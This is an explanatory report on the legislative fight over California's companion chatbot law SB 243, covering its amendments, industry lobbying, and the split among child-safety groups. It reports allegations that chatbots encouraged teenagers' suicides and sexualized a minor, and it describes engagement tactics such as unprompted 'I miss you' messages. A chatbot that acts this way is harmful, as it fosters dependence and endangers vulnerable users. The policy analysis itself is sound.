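# Lobbying and advocacy over California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

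## What SB 243 required and how its text changed in 2025

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI programs that people can talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced it on January 30, 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that offer such chatbots in California must keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, tell users in some circumstances that the chatbot is not human, and take further steps with users they know are minors. The law also contains a private right of action, which lets injured people, not only the state, sue over a violation.

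A press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, presented SB 243 as the first law of its kind in the country. That slightly overstates its novelty, since New York had already passed suicide and self-harm rules for companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) more precisely describes SB 243 as one of the first few such laws and the first with protections tailored to minors.

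During 2025, some trade groups that had fought the bill came to accept or support it, while some child-safety groups that had supported it withdrew their support. Much of their dispute is about the text, which was amended five times.

### The Setzer case

Padilla cited the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, as his reason for the bill. Setzer killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. The chatbot was named after Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, in federal court. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's co-founders.

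Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexualized conversations and that he had told it openly about his suicidal thoughts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) reprints an exchange in which the chatbot responded to his mention of suicide by telling him not to hurt himself, and another from the last night in which it urged him to "come home". Padilla's office emphasized that the chatbot had not given Garcia's son the resources he needed to get help, a gap that the bill's suicide protocol addresses.

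Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings. In January 2026, the parties to her own lawsuit agreed "in principle" to settle, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed the suit and left the parties 90 days to finalize the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings did not disclose those terms, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. Because the case settled, Garcia's account of what caused the death remains an allegation.

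In August 2025, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards after learning of a second death, that of Adam Raine, a California teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to take his own life. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so it mattered in practice whether the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover such products.

### Who and what the law covers

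The enacted text defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition sets no minimum revenue or number of users.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because of the word "capable", the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how it is marketed, so it is not limited to chatbots sold as companions, such as those from Replika and Character.AI. A later California law reuses the same words, which Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read as likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

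The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted that result. Its staff analysis for the July 8 hearing, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had told ChatGPT to play an inattentive boyfriend and came to love it. The analysis took "social needs" in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's sense, as the need to belong that friends, partners and family usually meet. On that reading, a program for practicing job interviews would not normally count, but one that remembers past conversations and comes to stand in for a close relationship would. The statute does not include this interpretation, so a court might draw the line elsewhere.

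### From January to July

The first draft of SB 243 was very different from later versions. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which collects every version with the changes marked, shows that the January text defined a chatbot as a "user-created character" that seemed to have a personality. That definition closely fits Character.AI but hardly fits ChatGPT.

Most of the duties in the January draft concerned minors. Operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. They would also have had to warn minors and their parents that chatbots may not suit some minors. Each year they would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation among minor users, and how many times those users went on to attempt or die by suicide. The draft already required operators to periodically remind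 users of any age that the chatbot was not human, and to undergo regular third-party audits. It did not include a suicide protocol or a private right of action.

Padilla added both on March 24. The same amendments dropped the counts of attempts and deaths, which operators could presumably seldom have known from their own records, and exempted bots used only for customer service. Amendments on March 28 gave the bill roughly the shape it kept until September. They added the present definition of a companion chatbot and extended the rule on rewards and the reports to all users. They also required the reminder at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, and made operators publish details of their suicide protocol.

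The rule on rewards covered those given unpredictably, which give users a reason to keep coming back for the next one. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill, wrote that other digital products had long used such "variable reward" mechanisms to increase engagement. As an example from chatbots, the Assembly's privacy committee pointed to unsolicited messages such as "I miss you", which some services send to users who have gone quiet. The second half of the rule was broader and required operators to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" by any means.

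Padilla later made two changes in response to the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of the March 28 version. The staff noted that the bill sent reports to the State Department of Health Care Services without specifying what the department should do with them. On April 21 Padilla redirected the reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which would post the data online. The staff also proposed making clear that the auditor had to be independent. On July 3 Padilla made that change and required operators to publish a high-level summary of each audit's results, free of charge. This July text was the last version before the bill's supporters split.

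### The September amendments

The Assembly amended the bill for the last time on September 4, when it was on the floor and all six committee votes were over. The table compares the July text with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | July text | Enacted law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouraging engagement | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving any user unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, usage or responses | No rule | Removed |
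| Notices that the chatbot is not human | To every user, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours | Only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human; no set interval | Narrowed |
| Suicide protocol | A protocol for addressing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm that a user expresses, including referral to crisis services; details on the operator's website | A protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content from reaching the user, including referral to crisis services if the user expresses such thoughts; details on the operator's website | Kept, with new wording |
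| Duties towards known minors | None beyond the duties towards all users | Tell the minor that they are interacting with AI; at least every three hours, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Added |
| Sexual content | No rule | For known minors, reasonable measures against sexually explicit visual material and against directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct | Added |
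| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a free public summary | No rule | Removed |
| Annual reports | How often the operator detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought it up; no delayed start | From July 1, 2027: number of crisis referrals, and protocols for handling suicidal ideation; operators must use evidence-based methods to measure it | Counts narrowed and start delayed; protocols and measurement rule added |
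| Exemptions | Bots used only for customer service | Also bots used only for business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance; some video game bots; some stand-alone voice assistants | Added |
| Private right of action | Injunctions, attorney's fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same | Kept |

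The core definition of a companion chatbot survived, as did the general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Amendments narrowed the three-hourly notice from all users to known minors and added a reminder to take a break. The new duties apply only if the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. The enacted text does not require operators to find out whether users are minors.

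SB 243's rule on sexual content covers visual material and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not mention other sexual conversation in text.

The new exemptions are conditional. A video game bot is exempt only if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice assistant is exempt only if it is a stand-alone device that does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to stir emotion in the user. The exemption for productivity tools covers bots used "only" for the listed purposes, so a general-purpose chatbot that also serves as someone's companion would have trouble qualifying.

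Two official summaries describe the amendments imprecisely. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the Senate's floor analysis, lists a delay to "the operative date" among the changes, but the only later date in the law is for annual reports. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis, describes self-reporting as a replacement for third-party audits. The July text already required both, so the amendments removed the audits and changed what the reports contain.

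SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a longer list, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the new duties start on July 1.

### The votes and the rival bill

The Senate first passed SB 243 on June 3, 2025, by 28 votes to 5. This was the April version, which still had the audits and the rule on rewards. The bill had gone through three Senate committees without a vote against it, and it went on to pass three Assembly committees with one vote against in each. The Assembly passed the amended text on September 10 by 59 to 1. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. It accepted them the next day by 33 to 3.

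Another bill was moving through the legislature at the same time, and it shaped both camps' choices about SB 243. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred operators from making companion chatbots available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists six:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
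- offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's views ahead of accuracy or safety
- optimizing engagement at the expense of these safeguards

SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot to a minor if it follows certain procedures. AB 1064 would have banned some chatbots for minors, depending on what the chatbots could foreseeably do. It also went further on age. Until 2027 the ban would have covered only users the operator knew to be children, and after that every user the operator had not reasonably determined to be an adult. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, while SB 243 had no outside sponsor. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* called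 the bills "dueling proposals", though Bauer-Kahan herself voted for SB 243 on the Assembly floor.

On October 13, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) includes SB 243 among its child-safety and technology bills. In his veto message, he wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI, and that adolescents needed to learn to use such tools safely. He pointed to SB 243 as the safeguard he had already approved and committed to working with legislators on a 2026 bill that would build on it.

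## Why technology trade groups opposed the bill, and why some came to accept it

Trade groups opposed SB 243 early on. In April 2025, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to lawmakers that the bill was "overbroad" and "vague", according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*. TechNet and CCIA represent many of the largest technology companies, while the Chamber represents California businesses more generally.

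The groups did not dispute the bill's purpose, but they objected to the products it covered, the duties it imposed and the way it would be enforced. Robert Boykin, TechNet's director for California, told a July hearing that his group "completely" agreed with the bill's intent, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). TechNet set out the objections in a letter on behalf of the whole coalition, and staff of the Assembly's privacy committee answered most of them in their July 8 analysis of the bill.

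### The coalition's objections

TechNet's main complaint was that the definition of a companion chatbot included general-purpose chatbots. It considered such a chatbot "significantly less likely to cause confusion about whether it is a bot" than one that plays a character, so it saw little reason to require notices, reports and audits. It also found the definition hard to apply. For example, it was unclear whether a chatbot that helps someone practice for a job interview meets a "social need", or whether one that can draw on a user's earlier questions can "sustain a relationship". CCIA (2025) raised the same worry about tutoring and customer service tools, although the July text already exempted bots used only for customer service.

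The committee's staff replied that the main danger was emotional dependence, and that people had become attached to general-purpose chatbots too. The woman who fell in love with ChatGPT had set it up to act as her boyfriend, so she presumably knew it was a chatbot. The staff read "social needs" as excluding most practice interviews. They defended covering chatbots with a memory because remembering is part of how relationships develop.

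That reply gives a good reason for covering general-purpose chatbots, but it doesn't settle TechNet's question about which ones the definition covers. Staff described the definition as covering a chatbot "designed or used" in a way that begins to meet emotional needs. The bill's broader test was whether the chatbot was "capable" of meeting them. If most people used a chatbot to draft emails and a few treated it as a partner, its operator would arguably have had to send the three-hourly notices to all of them under the July text. Boykin similarly said at the July hearing that the bill would cover Google's Gemini because it was capable of human-like conversation.

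TechNet also had a point about the notices. Staff wrote that the bill was not about users being tricked into thinking a chatbot was human, but said in the same analysis that it would help with bots that people cannot easily identify. If the main danger is dependence, reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little for users who already know that.

The coalition's next objection was that California already had a law on deceptive bots, SB 1001 of 2018. Staff answered again that deception was not the bill's only concern. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis gave a stronger answer a week later, explaining that SB 1001 applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243 required notices whatever the operator's intent. AB 410, another 2025 bill, overlapped more closely with SB 243 because it would have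 required bots to identify themselves at the start of every interaction. But AB 410 deferred to more specific rules such as those in SB 243, so companies would not have faced conflicting requirements.

TechNet argued that annual reports and outside audits would be expensive for general-purpose models and do little to reduce risk. Staff pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect talk of suicide and refer users to help. Staff thought it "reasonable to assume" that these companies also counted how often this happened, in which case reporting the number would add little work. They accepted that audits might cost money but wanted someone other than the companies to check compliance.

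Neither the letter as quoted in the analysis nor the staff's reply estimates the cost. The reply also discusses three large developers, while the bill applied to operators of any size. A small company without such detection systems would have had to build them and pay for the audits.

The objection about age verification was weaker. TechNet wrote that disclosures to minors would force companies to determine which users were minors, which would be costly and intrude on privacy. Staff replied that the July text required no such disclosures. Operators had to tell all users that companion chatbots might not suit some minors, which they could do without knowing anyone's age. TechNet's objection would have fit the January draft better, because it required warnings to minors and their parents. On the day of the hearing, CCIA nevertheless listed age verification among the bill's costs.

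Finally, the coalition opposed the private right of action. TechNet called it "overly punitive" and gave the example of a glitch that stopped a notice due every three hours from appearing. It preferred that only the state attorney general enforce the law, which it said would be more consistent and would let companies ask a regulator for guidance. It argued that private suits were open to abuse and tended to end in confidential settlements, from which other companies could learn nothing.

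The Judiciary Committee's staff answered this objection, though the privacy committee's staff did not. They noted that a person could sue only over an "injury in fact," meaning a concrete harm that had happened or was about to happen. A missing notice would not be enough unless it led to such harm, for example by worsening a mental illness. They expected most successful plaintiffs to claim their actual losses, which would almost certainly exceed the $1,000 minimum.

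This largely deals with the glitch example, but not with TechNet's other two points, about settlements and guidance. A company may also still have to pay lawyers to get a weak claim dismissed. Defending private suits at the hearing, Padilla acknowledged that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse", but said that people harmed in this way needed a remedy specific to that harm.

### The free-speech objections

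The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, opposed the bill for a different reason. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes at length, it argued that three provisions of the bill would violate the First Amendment. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that regulate speech because of its content. To survive, such a law must serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

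EFF objected to the rule against giving users unpredictable rewards and encouraging engagement, because it doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify a restriction on all users, adults included. It accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but said that operators could not tell from the bill what sort of suicide protocol would be sufficient. It also objected to the warning that companion chatbots might not suit some minors, because this assumed that every such chatbot was risky for them.

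Much of the dispute depends on whether a rule about how a chatbot behaves is a rule about speech. GovTech's *Lawmakers Tackle Potential Dangers of AI Chatbots After Parents Raise Concerns* reports that Padilla presented the bill as a response to "inherently dangerous" product design. That description fits the rule on unpredictable rewards fairly well but the suicide protocol less well, because an operator can apply the protocol only by looking at what the user has said.

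In April, Padilla told reporters that he didn't see a First Amendment issue, but by July he was telling the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he would keep working on the problem. The committee's staff were most worried about the annual reports because of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked key parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the state was probably compelling speech unconstitutionally.

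SB 243's reports raised a similar problem, since operators would have had to identify and count conversations about suicide. Staff also saw important differences from the social media law, because the bill asked for less information, did not make companies define controversial categories, and concerned suicide risk rather than political opinion. They still suggested that Padilla narrow the reporting requirement, and he was willing to. The September amendments replaced the two counts of suicidal talk with a count of the times the operator referred users to crisis services.

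Staff were less concerned about the notices that a chatbot is not human. They expected this requirement to survive a challenge because courts give states more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures, although a court might still ask whether the notices were too frequent.

The Daily Journal reported in July that TechNet and other industry groups had brought a series of cases against state technology laws and had often won. Because a lawsuit was a real risk, EFF's argument mattered even to legislators who disagreed with it.

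### How the groups divided after the September amendments

The trade groups had opposed the July text together but reacted differently to the final version. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several came to back SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, the stricter bill on chatbots for minors, particularly after winning concessions.

CCIA changed its position most clearly, testifying against SB 243 in July but later supporting it. CalMatters quotes CCIA as saying the amended bill would "provide a safer environment for children" without "an overbroad ban on AI products". Aodhan Downey, CCIA's policy manager, called SB 243 "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064.

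The amendments had removed the audits and narrowed the notices, two of CCIA's complaints in July. But the definition still covered general-purpose chatbots and people could still sue, both of which CCIA had opposed. It probably accepted the bill despite these objections largely because it preferred SB 243 to AB 1064. Downey warned that AB 1064's standards were subjective, such as the one against putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, and could bring a wave of lawsuits. An operator can check fairly easily whether it has published a protocol or displayed a notice, as SB 243 requires, but would find it much harder to show in advance that a chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, the standard in AB 1064.

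The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, made the same comparison. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in the *Times of San Diego* that SB 243 was "practical, targeted, and workable", while AB 1064 described AI companions so broadly that it could discourage companies from developing educational tools for children. The article circulated in the legislature in the weeks before the final votes, so Kovacevich may have written it before the September amendments. If he did, his praise was not a response to them.

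TechNet remained opposed to SB 243. Boykin said that the bill "establishes clearer rules" than AB 1064 but that TechNet still had "concerns with its approach". *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025) listed TechNet among the bill's opponents on the day Newsom signed it.

It is unclear whether TechNet asked Newsom to veto SB 243. The headline of Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) suggests that industry groups wanted vetoes of both SB 243 and AB 1064. But in the article, Megan Stokes of CCIA confirmed only that her own group would send a veto letter on AB 1064, and said she believed TechNet was planning one on SB 243. TechNet did not respond to the newspaper, and no such letter appears to have become public. The article also quotes TechNet as calling the definition too broad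 "despite recent amendments", but that sentence was already in the coalition's July letter, so it is not a response to the September changes.

The American Innovators Network asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 243 and AB 1064, in letters that Lima-Strong obtained. Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and startup incubator Y Combinator led this coalition of AI startups and entrepreneurs. The coalition had objected to private suits before, and now argued that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that smaller companies, with less money to defend themselves, would struggle to absorb. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed AB 1064, but Lima-Strong does not give its final position on SB 243.

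### Lobbying and advertising

Lima-Strong reviewed state disclosure filings and reported that some of the groups spent these sums lobbying the legislature in the first half of 2025.

| Group | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 |
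| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |

The four industry groups together spent close to $500,000 on lobbying, about five times as much as the two child-safety groups. Every group in the table also lobbied on other bills, and the filings do not show how much of its total each group spent on SB 243.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*, reported a much larger estimate, that the industry had spent at least $2.5 million fighting California's AI bills in the session's first six months. The estimate covers several bills, not only SB 243, and came from Tech Oversight California, which was itself involved in the fight.

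All these sums also stop at the end of June, before the July text existed and more than two months before the September amendments. Lima-Strong expected lobbying to have peaked in the third quarter, but those filings were not yet public in late September, and no later report on the bill appears to give the totals. The available figures are therefore very weak evidence of how hard anyone lobbied for the final changes.

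The advertising was mainly about other bills, and none of the ads Lima-Strong describes named SB 243. Lima-Strong found in Meta's ad library that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, which the ads said would "hurt classrooms", and dozens more opposed another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064. Bauer-Kahan said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

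### What OpenAI and Character.AI said

Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to have taken a public position on SB 243 before Newsom signed it. Trade groups often speak for companies that prefer not to comment themselves, but a group's position does not show what any one member wanted.

Character.AI had the most obvious stake, since the bill grew out of a death linked to its service. When reporters asked about the bill in April 2025, spokeswoman Chelsea Harrison said the company took safety seriously and welcomed "working with regulators and lawmakers" on legislation for the field. She pointed to new safety features, including a tool that shows parents how much time their teenagers spend on the service, but neither supported nor opposed the bill. In its defense against Megan Garcia's lawsuit, the company had argued that a ruling for her would violate its users' right to free speech, but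 that does not show what it thought of SB 243.

Two months before Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI (2025) wrote to him urging California to take the lead in harmonizing state AI rules with national and international standards. The company warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without making AI safer. This argument was about AI laws in general, so it might imply some reluctance about a California chatbot law, but it is not a position on SB 243.

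After the signing, OpenAI called the legislation a "meaningful move forward" for AI safety, according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*, which cites CNBC. The article covers a package of bills, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant SB 243 alone.

Before SB 243 took effect, OpenAI announced a ballot initiative that reused the law's language. The initiative would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses to add further chatbot protections, according to *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Padilla said he was "disgusted" and accused OpenAI of hijacking a law he had meant as a starting point. The initiative suggests that OpenAI could accept SB 243 as enacted, but not that it had wanted the law beforehand.

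OpenAI later agreed with Common Sense Media on rules that would go further than SB 243. These included age verification and audits, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*. By August 2026 the company was urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, as O'Leary (2026) wrote on its behalf in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

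## Why child-safety groups withdrew their support

Common Sense Media endorsed SB 243 on February 3, 2025, four days after Padilla introduced it. It welcomed the bill's limits on engagement tactics that harm minors and its requirement that operators report instances of harm (Common Sense Media, 2025). Amina Fazlullah, the group's head of tech policy advocacy, emphasized the reports, which she expected to give the public a better idea of the scale of the problem and to warn pediatricians, parents, and policymakers.

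The group argued in a letter, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, that companies intentionally design AI companions to be addictive. A chatbot, it said, is always available, gives the user its whole attention and echoes what the user already believes. No friend can match that, so the appeal is strongest for people whose social needs are unmet. The group was especially worried about children, who get no practice with a chatbot at handling the conflict, other points of view and emotional effort that real relationships involve.

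The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP-CA) similarly argued that unpredictable rewards could lead to compulsive use. It described chatbots as "persuasive agents" rather than mere tools.

Both groups cared a lot about how companies design chatbots to hold people's attention, and Common Sense also wanted data on harm. The September amendments removed the rule on rewards and engagement, and narrowed and delayed the required reports.

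### Tech Oversight California's letter

Tech Oversight California is the state branch of the Tech Oversight Project, a technology watchdog funded by the Omidyar Network and other philanthropies. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, wrote to Padilla on September 7, three days after the amendments, to withdraw the group's support. Haworth (2025) objected to four changes:

- The amendments cut back the notices to users and set "the lowest possible bar" for keeping minors away from sexual content. The new protections for minors also depended on actual knowledge of a user's age, a standard that Haworth said operators could easily ignore.
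- They exempted video games, where she said chatbots were already causing problems for children, and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa products.
- They removed the independent audits.
- They delayed the annual reports until July 2027.

Part of the worry about actual knowledge is that a company with extra duties only towards users it knows are minors can avoid those duties by not finding out how old its users are. On the reports, Haworth later told the *Sacramento Bee* that "kids are dying now", according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*.

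Haworth did not list the removal of the rule on rewards and engagement, the change that most damaged the groups' original case. She may well have minded it, since she wrote that other amendments also concerned her. Still, her stated reasons for leaving only partly match the reasons Common Sense and the pediatricians had given for joining.

She also argued that passing the amended bill could do harm. She called it "little more than value signaling" and warned that it would give parents and other users a false sense of protection, and that other states might then copy the bill.

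Haworth added that the bill could "limit pathways to redress", but she didn't explain how. This seems to be the weakest part of her letter, because SB 243 kept its private right of action and its remedies add to those in other laws. It therefore doesn't stop a family from bringing a lawsuit like Megan Garcia's.

Assembly members had access to these objections before they voted, because the California Legislature's updated floor analysis reprinted the letter. The analysis also acknowledged that the bill had lost some of its support because of the amendments.

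### The other withdrawals

Common Sense Media and AAP-CA also withdrew their support in the days before the final votes, in letters that circulated inside the legislature. Lima-Strong obtained the letters, which neither group appears to have published.

AAP-CA shared Haworth's two main worries, telling lawmakers that the weakened bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were safe and could set a harmful precedent for other states. It said the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless lawmakers restored key protections, including the audits.

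Mothers Against Media Addiction, an advocacy group, also withdrew its support. Its founder, Julie Scelfo, blamed "disappointing and typical dirty tricks" by tech groups to dilute the bill. Her quoted statement criticizes how the amendments came about but doesn't single out any of them.

Common Sense gave the least detailed public explanation. Its founder and chief executive, James Steyer, told Lima-Strong that what had happened to SB 243 was "very disappointing". CalMatters reported more generally that child-safety advocates thought the changes conceded too much to the tech industry.

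Steyer was blunter after Newsom signed the bill. He said it provided "minimal protections", had been "heavily watered down" after pressure from large tech companies, and was "basically a Nothing Burger", according to Newsday (2025). But Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) celebrated two other laws he signed that day, one requiring warning labels on social media and one setting up a system to signal users' ages to online services.

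### The move to AB 1064

On September 8, the day after Haworth's letter, a coalition of children's and consumer groups urged the state Senate to pass AB 1064. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) reports that more than two dozen organizations backed the bill, including AAP-CA and Tech Oversight California. Steyer called AB 1064 "the only bill in the country" that gave children AI safety without sacrificing innovation, implying that SB 243 no longer did so.

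Common Sense sponsored AB 1064 and had already backed both bills when it dropped SB 243, the weaker of the two. Wolffe reported that Adam Raine's parents also pressed Newsom to sign AB 1064.

AB 1064 was itself a compromise by then. The April version would have created a standards board to help regulate a wide range of AI products that children use. Bauer-Kahan later narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and a short list of serious harms. According to the California Legislature's analysis, these changes removed several provisions that had drawn objections, while the bill's supporters attributed them to the state's budget problems. Common Sense presented the narrower bill as better focused.

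The groups were willing to accept amendments, and they probably judged the two bills by what was left in each. AB 1064 still had its central ban, while SB 243 had lost its audits and its only rule on addictive design.

After the veto, Steyer said in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that the group would work to strengthen the bill that fall and try to pass it in 2026.

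### Supporters who stayed

Megan Garcia welcomed the law. In a statement that Senator Steve Padilla's office published at the signing, she said companies would finally have to protect users who tell a chatbot they are thinking of suicide. She thanked Padilla and his co-authors for acting quickly and praised them as leaders who were "not influenced by big tech", which was nearly the opposite of Steyer's verdict the same day.

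The Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, also supported the bill to the end. Its letter, which an earlier version of the California Legislature's floor analysis quotes more fully, praised the bill's measures against addiction, frequent notices that the chatbot is not a person, and suicide protocol. The group's continued support is a little surprising because the amendments removed the measures against addiction and cut back the notices.

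The coalition's founders nevertheless thanked Senator Steve Padilla when the bill passed and asked Newsom to sign it quickly, according to *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Padilla's office. At the signing, co-founder Jai Jaisimha called the law "an important first step" and said he looked forward to adapting the rules as people learned more about the harms.

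It is harder to tell who else still supported the bill. The Senate's final floor analysis lists three supporters as of September 10: the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. But the list is not very reliable, because it leaves out the Transparency Coalition and still counts CCIA, a trade group that had come to support the bill, as an opponent. In the letter quoted in the analysis, the psychiatrists praise reports on suicidal ideation among minors, a feature of the January draft, so the letter doesn't show what they thought of the amendments.

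Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, said she "could not be more relieved" that Newsom had signed the bill. She worried about children, but also about older people with cognitive impairment and people with delusional disorders. AB 1064 protected only minors, so it would have done little for most people in the latter two groups.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, took a position between the two sides. It considered AB 1064's limits on companion chatbots more substantial than SB 243's but noted that SB 243 did set some.

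### Padilla's defense of the compromise

Padilla told Lima-Strong that he would "of course" have wanted the strongest protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. He also wanted rules in force by January 2026. He thought lawmakers had "missed a window" to regulate social media when it first became widespread, and he did not want to repeat that with chatbots.

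The governor was a more serious obstacle than the legislature. Newsom had vetoed a major AI safety bill the year before, and Padilla said he had been working "very collaboratively" with the governor's office. The need for votes in the legislature doesn't seem to explain much about the changes to the bill, because the Senate had already passed a version with the audits and the rule on engagement by a wide margin, and the July text had met little resistance in the Assembly's committees.

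No one knows whether Newsom would have vetoed the July text. His stated objection to AB 1064 was that it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. That would not have been a good reason to reject audits or more frequent notices. But he could have had other objections, and Padilla was better placed than the advocates to know them.

Josh Becker, the bill's other lead author, seems to have thought that the amendments improved it, whereas Padilla accepted them to get a law passed. Becker told TechCrunch that the bill struck "the right balance" because it avoided requirements that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing", according to *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*. Common Sense had little reason to agree with him, since the reports were one of its main reasons for supporting the bill.

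Padilla also said that no one had to choose between the bills. He thought they could "operate in harmony", with SB 243 covering users of all ages and AB 1064 adding stricter rules for minors. Bauer-Kahan agreed, saying that children deserved stronger protections but that "everyone deserves some level of protection". In 2026 the Assembly privacy committee, which she chairs, described AB 1064 as "complementary" to SB 243.

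Padilla was right that the two bills were legally compatible, but the advocates had reason to worry that Newsom would sign the weaker one and treat the problem as solved, at least for that year.

### Is false assurance a reason to prefer no law?

After the legislature passed SB 243, Haworth called the bill "worse than doing nothing" and said it "does more harm than good", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*. This is a much stronger claim than Steyer's "Nothing Burger", which implies that the bill is useless but not harmful.

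The groups that withdrew mostly seemed to want a stronger law rather than no law. AAP-CA asked lawmakers to restore what they had cut. Haworth's letter withdrew support without declaring opposition, and none of the groups appears to have asked Newsom to veto the bill.

False assurance would make SB 243 worse than no law only if it made parents less careful and the resulting harm outweighed any good the suicide protocol and reminders do. None of the groups offered evidence of that. Most parents may never hear of the law. Those who use the chatbots themselves should see a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which should, if anything, make them more careful.

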